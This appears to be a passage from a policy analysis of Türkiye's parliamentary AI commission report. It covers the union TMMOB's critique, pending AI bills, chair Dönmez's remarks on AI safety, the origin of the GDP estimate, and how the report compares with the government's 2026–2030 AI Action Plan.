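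The argument for this is that the chambers have technical knowledge, experience of professional oversight and some distance from the government. But TMMOB notes in its critique that its members design, develop and operate AI systems, so the chambers would be inspecting their own members' work. Requiring each chamber's approval would also add to the institutional crowding that TMMOB criticises. These objections don't weaken TMMOB's points about the authority's missing powers or about imports, which readers can check against the report.

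Dönmez does not appear to have answered the critique directly. In September 2026 he called for strong coordination between the state, the private sector and universities, and for regulation in the right place, at the right time and in the right measure. His statement leaves open what the authority could do, and his list of partners omits the professional chambers.

### The bills already in the Assembly

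TMMOB reports that the executive summary mentions two AI laws in preparation, but does not identify them. One may be the bill that Digital Transformation Office officials described to the commission in February 2025. The other may be the Turkish AI law proposed in recommendation 27. The Assembly had meanwhile received several AI bills, but none carries out all of the commission's proposals.

| Date | What the bill would do | Sponsor |
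|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | Create a first general AI law | Not named in the legal summaries |
| 7 November 2025 | Amend five laws on AI content, data and liability | Probably Halil Öztürk (MHP) |
| 5 December 2025 | Require labels on AI-generated content, with prison for non-compliance | Not named in the legal summary |
| 9 January 2026 | Fine platforms that allow AI-generated content without the consent of the person concerned | Not named in the legal summary |
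| 26 June 2026 | Create a fund to help society adjust to AI and automation | Lütfü Türkkan (İYİ Party) |

The bill of November 2025 is the most ambitious of the recent ones. Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments To Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) brought it to wider attention that December, and Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* gives its number as 2/3358. Its sponsor and date are less certain. *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025), a news item from the free-speech group Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim, reported in September that Halil Öztürk had submitted a bill against the misuse of AI. (He is not the CHP's Hasan Öztürk, who sat on the commission.) CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* (2025) describes the same contents but dates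 the bill to 23 July. Perhaps Öztürk submitted it before the summer recess and the Assembly registered it in November.

*Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Gide, sets out the bill's 11 articles. Content providers and AI developers would share responsibility for blocking AI-generated content within six hours if it violated personal rights or threatened public security. Deepfakes would need a label, and failing to provide one could cost between 500,000 and 5 million lira. Service providers would have to open their AI systems' training data to audit, test for security weaknesses, reduce the systems' false statements, and provide human review for high-risk uses. Using a discriminatory dataset would count as a breach of data security.

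The bill would also treat a user who directed an AI system to commit a crime as the offender. According to CBC Law, the developer's penalty would rise by half if the system's design or training had made the crime possible. CBC Law reads the rule as covering crimes in general, while Gide reads it as limited to insult. Moroğlu Arseven explains that both readings are possible because the wording is general but would go into the Criminal Code's article on insult.

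The bill would let the existing telecoms regulator order the immediate blocking of AI-generated content that threatened public order or election security. Anyone who disobeyed could be fined up to 10 million lira. The bill therefore has the enforcement powers that the commission's proposed authority lacks, but it gives them to an agency that polices internet content. It also makes Çelenk's fear that the state might use an AI law against free expression somewhat more plausible, because "public order" is a broad ground for blocking something within hours.

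Under the bill of 5 December, content providers who failed to label AI-generated material could go to prison for one to three years, according to Babalioglu, Celik and Bahar in *Türkiye's parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content*. The bill links this failure to the offence of publicly spreading misleading information, which parliament created in 2022. Their summary mentions no exception for harmless content.

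CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability for* describes the January bill, which would fine a platform 5% of its annual turnover each time it allowed AI-generated content about a person without that person's consent. CMS considers this bill and the December one parts of a coordinated approach, but it names no common sponsor. Only deputies can introduce bills in Türkiye, except for the budget, so several bills on one subject don't necessarily reflect a government plan.

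*Yapay Zekâ, Otomasyon ve Sosyal Dönüşüm Uyum Fonu Kurulması Hakkında Kanun Teklifi* (Türkkan, 2026) proposes the adjustment fund. The Assembly's presidency sent the bill to the commission for industry, trade, energy, natural resources, information and technology, with the health and labour commission in a secondary role. A permanent technology commission could take over such bills from the industry commission, which also deals with mines and power stations.

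None of these bills appears to have become law. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists what is probably the 2024 bill as not enacted. CBC Law reported in November 2025 that the bill amending five laws was still with a parliamentary commission. Öztürk's bill has better prospects than one from the opposition because he is a deputy for the MHP, which belongs to the governing alliance.

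### Dönmez's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 15 September 2026 Dönmez issued a written statement on AI, which Son Dakika presented as his contribution to an international debate over warnings that AI could destroy humanity and calls to slow its development. Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi* quotes him calling the warnings from the heads of AI companies extremely important and asking whether humanity's ability to control the technology was growing as fast as the technology itself.

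Dönmez then gave three reasons why *güvenlik* was no longer a theoretical matter: AI agents could act with limited human oversight, AI systems were playing a growing part in critical processes, and the risk of misuse was increasing. The first is a safety concern in the strict sense, and comes closer to the problem of losing control than anything in the published accounts of the draft. In the quoted passages, he did not mention extinction or propose any limit on what developers may build.

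He concluded that Türkiye should build the capacity to develop AI safely rather than stop it, and said the aim was to create an order with Türkiye at the steering wheel. This fits the commission's mandate, which put AI's gains before its risks. But the companies he was responding to develop the most advanced systems abroad, and a Turkish strategy or authority would have little influence over how fast they work. Its main task would be to decide which of their products Türkiye accepts and on what terms, and TMMOB found nothing about this in the report.

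Dönmez also said that Türkiye still had to build its legal and oversight structures for AI, and he presented the authority and the security strategy as recommendations. The authority and the AI law both appeared to remain proposals in early December 2026. The government could set up the authority quickly, as there is a recent precedent. In January 2025 the president created a cybersecurity agency by decree, and parliament passed a law setting out its powers two months later.

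## What the report proposes for data, computing power, skills and industry

The draft report also describes how Türkiye could produce more of the AI it uses, aiming to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. It starts from a list of national strengths and weaknesses, summarised by Hürriyet Daily News. The strengths are a young and fairly well-educated population, strong universities, a strategic location and experience in the defence industry. The weaknesses are a shortage of good data and specialists, gaps in the digital infrastructure, and regulation that slows innovation.

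Few published figures support this list. The executive summary counts more than thirty universities with undergraduate AI degrees and more than thirty with AI research centres. TMMOB replies that none of the departments is accredited yet, because a department can apply only after its first students graduate, four years after it opens. It is also too early to know whether graduates will find work. Özdemir adds that Türkiye has risen from 44th to 34th place in global AI indexes since 2021 and has nearly 1,000 AI ventures, but he does not name the indexes and does not always separate the report's figures from his own.

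According to TurkStat, 39.4% of people aged 16 to 24 use AI tools, compared with 19.2% of the whole population. But building AI takes different skills. *Kapsayıcı Büyüme için Dijital Dönüşüm*, a study of AI and work by the foundation İNGEV, reports that Turkish schools teach too little critical thinking and digital literacy, and that most small firms are weak even at using basic business software. Türkiye's AI industry is also small. İSTKA, the Istanbul Development Agency, put the country's share of the world AI market in 2024 at 0.2%, or about 600 million dollars. Its share of the world economy is a little over 1%.

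The published accounts give no budget for any of the proposals below and no deadline except 2030. They rarely identify who would do the work.

### Data and language models

The report calls for a National Data Strategy, a national programme of Turkish-language datasets and faster development of Turkish-language models. The models depend on the datasets because language models learn from text, and there is much less text in Turkish than in English. Özdemir mentions a TÜBİTAK model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and another that the defence company Baykar aims to train on a trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion in 2024.

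TMMOB points out that language models already exist and asks what would be new. The dataset programme is a reasonable answer, since better text would help every developer of a Turkish model. TMMOB also complains that the report never mentions free software, which the union thinks should be a main goal.

Recommendations 21 and 22 apparently ask public bodies to record shared information in the same format. TMMOB supports this but warns that many institutions would have to change their databases. It also warns that similar efforts over many years have made little progress. It suggests starting with details that nearly every institution holds, such as names, addresses and education.

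Access to data is a harder problem, and TMMOB found no rules in the report on when a company may use public data or when the state may use a company's. Officials could not give Arslan a clear rule on this in February 2025. A data strategy could still set one, but the commission seems to have left the strategy's content to others.

### Data centres, chips and fibre

According to TMMOB, the report promises new data centres several times without explaining where their electricity and internet connections would come from. It also lacks rules on their energy use and environmental damage.

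Özdemir lists domestic chip infrastructure among the main recommendations. TMMOB considers this unrealistic, arguing that Türkiye produces no semiconductors and cannot even assemble its own computers and phones. That argument is too harsh, since several foreign brands assemble phones in Türkiye and Mustafa Kaya had told the Assembly that the country made some of its own chips. But TMMOB is right about the most advanced AI chips, which only a few companies can manufacture, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

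TMMOB's best-known figure is that Türkiye has only 15% of the fibre-optic cable it needs. The union says the country has about 605,000 kilometres and needs at least 4 million. The 605,000 comes from the telecoms regulator's annual report for 2024. TMMOB attributes the 4 million to unnamed experts and does not explain how they calculated it. The shortage matters less for data centres, which need a few very fast connections, than for homes and small firms that want to use AI services. Electricity is probably the more serious constraint, but TMMOB mentions only power cuts in many towns and gives no figures.

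### Specialists and other workers

Recommendation 3 concerns reversing the brain drain. TMMOB asks how many people have come back so far, what jobs they took and what they produced. The National AI Strategy included a promise to publish research on the subject, and the union wants to know what happened to that research. The commission knew that the outflow of AI talent was growing, so the report needed at least a target for returns, but TMMOB mentions none in its comments.

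The proposed Digital Talent Office (recommendation 24) is similarly vague, since the published accounts give its name but not its tasks, staff or parent institution. Recommendation 68 would apparently recognise "prompt engineering", the writing of instructions for AI systems, as a profession. TMMOB strongly opposes this because it does not consider prompt writing to be even a job title. The skill does look too narrow and short-lived for an official occupation.

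The union's larger complaint is that the report treats AI mainly as a way to raise productivity and cut costs. The union expects employers to do the same work with fewer engineers, architects and technical staff, and to offer those who remain lower pay and less secure contracts. It also found nothing in the report on the pay and rights of people who label data for AI training. Hürriyet Daily News does not mention job losses in its account of the draft. This is surprising after a hearing on employment, although the full text may discuss job losses outside the recommendations.

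### Companies and priority sectors

For industry, the report proposes supporting "national champions" and producing more "Turcorns", Turkish start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. According to the executive summary, 477 AI start-ups have so far received 539 million lira of support, an average of 1.13 million lira each, or about 27,000 dollars at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the summary. TMMOB estimates an experienced programmer's gross pay at 150,000 lira or more, presumably per month, so the average grant would pay for one programmer for at most about seven and a half months.

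A few grants may have been much larger than the average, and because of inflation, older grants were worth more than the same amount of lira is today. Even so, the average grant is enough to fund a prototype but far too little to create a national champion.

TMMOB thinks the sums are too low, but it is also wary of larger ones. It says the report does not specify who should qualify for support or how the state would measure the results. The union fears that many projects would be worthless and that the money could go to companies close to the government, so it asks for regular public accounts. It also wants public bodies to develop free AI tools for citizens.

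The report names health, education, agriculture and defence as sectors in which Türkiye could take a leading role.

- **Health:** the executive summary's example is the Turkish Brain Project, which helps doctors find abnormalities in MRI scans. TMMOB asks whether hospitals use it widely and whether anyone has evaluated it.
- **Agriculture:** recommendation 9 would support farmers' use of AI. TMMOB finds this unrealistic while farmers lack more basic help, but could accept it as a policy for cooperatives.
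- **Defence:** the country already has successful companies here, so this is the sector where the claim to leadership is most credible.
- **Education:** the published accounts describe the risks to students' data in more detail than any plan for leadership.

### Where the GDP estimate comes from

The executive summary estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could by itself add 2 to 2.5 trillion lira (50 to 60 billion dollars) a year to GDP within ten years. TMMOB asks what data and method the estimate is based on.

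The estimate almost certainly comes from Implement Consulting Group's *Yapay zekanın Türkiye’deki ekonomik potansiyeli* (2024), a study that Google commissioned. The two match in their dollar range, ten-year period and claim that generative AI alone could achieve this. The study's lira figure is lower, at 1.2 to 1.4 trillion, because it uses the 2023 exchange rate. The commission seems to have converted the dollars again at about 41 lira to the dollar, roughly the rate in autumn 2025.

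The consultants divided Türkiye's 31 million jobs by how much of the work generative AI could do. They expected people to work with AI in 55% of jobs, AI to partly or fully replace 4%, and no automation in the other 41%. Greater productivity in the first group would bring in 42 to 48 billion dollars. Another 10 to 12 billion would come from people who moved to other work after AI took over their old tasks. They then subtracted about 2 billion because some of these people would be less productive in their new jobs.

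The estimated gain is about 5% of Türkiye's GDP in 2023, assuming that firms adopt the technology widely. With a five-year delay, it falls to 1%. Implement Consulting Group also warns of great uncertainty about what the technology can do and how fast it will spread, and says that ordinary growth forecasts may already include part of the gain. The passage that TMMOB quotes includes none of these caveats.

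The passage is also easy to misread because it describes the gain as extra growth. In the study, annual output after about ten years would be 5% higher than without generative AI, which is equivalent to half a percentage point of extra growth a year over the decade.

The report uses an updated exchange rate but an outdated figure for the size of the economy. Parliament's minutes include a forecast that national income would pass 1.5 trillion dollars by the end of the year, evidently 2025, and 5% of that would be at least 75 billion dollars. Google sells AI services and has an interest in high estimates, but the number is not absurd. The 4% assumption about jobs looks weaker and may well be too low, because AI systems can do far more work on their own than they could in early 2024.

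### Leadership by 2030

Hürriyet Daily News describes the goal for 2030 as global leadership, while TMMOB's comments on recommendations 1 and 14 refer to regional leadership, with global power coming later. Turkey has 0.2% of the world market and will not lead the world within four years. Regional leadership is more plausible, but Israel and the Gulf states, which are in the same region, have invested heavily in AI.

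TMMOB thinks 2030 is too soon even for the regional goal, since Türkiye would first need new laws, better networks, more data centres and products that sell abroad. It also objects that the report does not examine how far the government met its targets for 2021–2025. Commission members had asked for this review, and the report could at least have said that the state had no count of AI jobs.

One of those targets was for AI to contribute 5% of GDP. Turkey was probably far below that target in 2024, because İSTKA's market size figure of 600 million dollars was less than 0.1% of GDP that year, although market size and contribution to GDP are different measures. The Google study projects a gain of 5% of GDP about a decade later than the target.

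TMMOB says the report does not discuss investment and operating budgets enough, so the report may contain some figures. No published account gives a budget figure for a specific recommendation.

### What the government's action plan took up

The Türkiye AI Action Plan 2026–2030 (*Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*), published by the Ministry of Industry and Technology, gives more figures. The ministry drew on the commission's report, other documents, workshops with nearly 500 professionals and more than 2,200 proposals from citizens. The minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, does not say in his foreword which source each idea came from, so the matches below show that the plan agrees with the report but do not prove that the report influenced it.

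| The report's proposal | Action in the plan | Target | Timing and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strategy and shared datasets | 3 | National Data Library with at least 2,000 public datasets; three pilot data-sharing areas | Pilots in 2026–2027; no sum |
| Data centres | 5 | 1 gigawatt of capacity | Within the plan period; at least 10 billion dollars, mostly private |
| More specialists | 2 | 10,000 advanced specialists and 100,000 professionals who can apply AI in their own field | End of 2027; no sum |
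| Funding for start-ups | 10 | A research fund, and a growth fund for at least 20 start-ups | No date; at least 10 billion lira and 15 billion lira |
| Turkish-language models | 11 and 15 | Models for particular sectors; a joint language model for the Turkic languages | Commercial use of the sector models in 2028–2030; no sum in the summary |

The closest match is a programme for National AI Champions within the data action. Companies would compete for access to data, computing power and test sites, and would keep the support only if they performed well. The programme covers health, agriculture and defence, as the report proposed, but includes e-commerce instead of education. The growth fund would have an independent investment committee and report regularly to the public. As written, these terms address much of TMMOB's criticism of the incentives.

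The sums are also much larger than before. The research fund alone would be more than eighteen times the 539 million lira in the report. If the growth fund split all its money equally among 20 start-ups, each would receive 750 million lira, though it may support more companies and can also lend money or invest through other funds.

In June 2026, Kacır promised $3 billion of public money for data centres to attract $10 billion from private investors, according to Invest in Türkiye's *Minister Kacır Announces USD 3 Billion Public Funding Program* (2026). The action plan requires at least 60% of the electricity in supply contracts to come from renewable or nuclear sources. Data centres that drew 1 gigawatt all year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, about 2.5% of Türkiye's current electricity consumption. The plan partly answers TMMOB's question about energy, but it leaves yearly targets for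 power and network capacity to a later computing strategy. It would also speed up environmental approvals, while TMMOB wanted stricter environmental rules.

Researchers and small firms would get a fairly small part of the new capacity. The plan offers them and other users 10 million hours of GPU time a year, equal to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously, while data centres with a gigawatt of power could hold several hundred thousand. The GPU time would still help the academics who had complained to Çakırözer about access to the supercomputer.

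The training targets are easier to check than the old target of 50,000 AI jobs, because the ministry only has to count people who complete a programme. But it has given itself less than two years to train 10,000 advanced specialists. To limit the brain drain, the plan offers fast visas for foreign experts and scholarships that require graduates to work in Türkiye, but it sets no target for bringing Turkish researchers home.

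The report gives other workers more attention than TMMOB found in it. Within a year, the ministry and İŞKUR are to publish a map of the occupations that AI threatens most. At least one million workers would then have their prospects assessed by 2030, and the ministry wants 60% of those it refers onward to move into a new job, an improved role or further certification. Counting certification makes the target easier to meet, because a worker can earn a certificate without getting a new job or an improved role. The talent action does not address wage pressure or the people who label data.

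The plan leaves out several of the report's proposals. Its governance chapter creates a National AI Board under the president and leaves daily management to the ministry, but it does not include a Türkiye AI Authority. The ministry also leads on skills, and there is no Digital Talent Office. The summaries of the 16 actions mention neither a chip factory nor the AI-supported crisis and disaster centre. For hardware, the plan relies on buying from several suppliers.

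The plan shares one of the report's weaknesses. According to the plan, every action has a clear budget framework, but annual implementation plans will set the cost and source of funding for each one. The actions on data and skills, which respond to two of the weaknesses the commission identified, contain no amounts.
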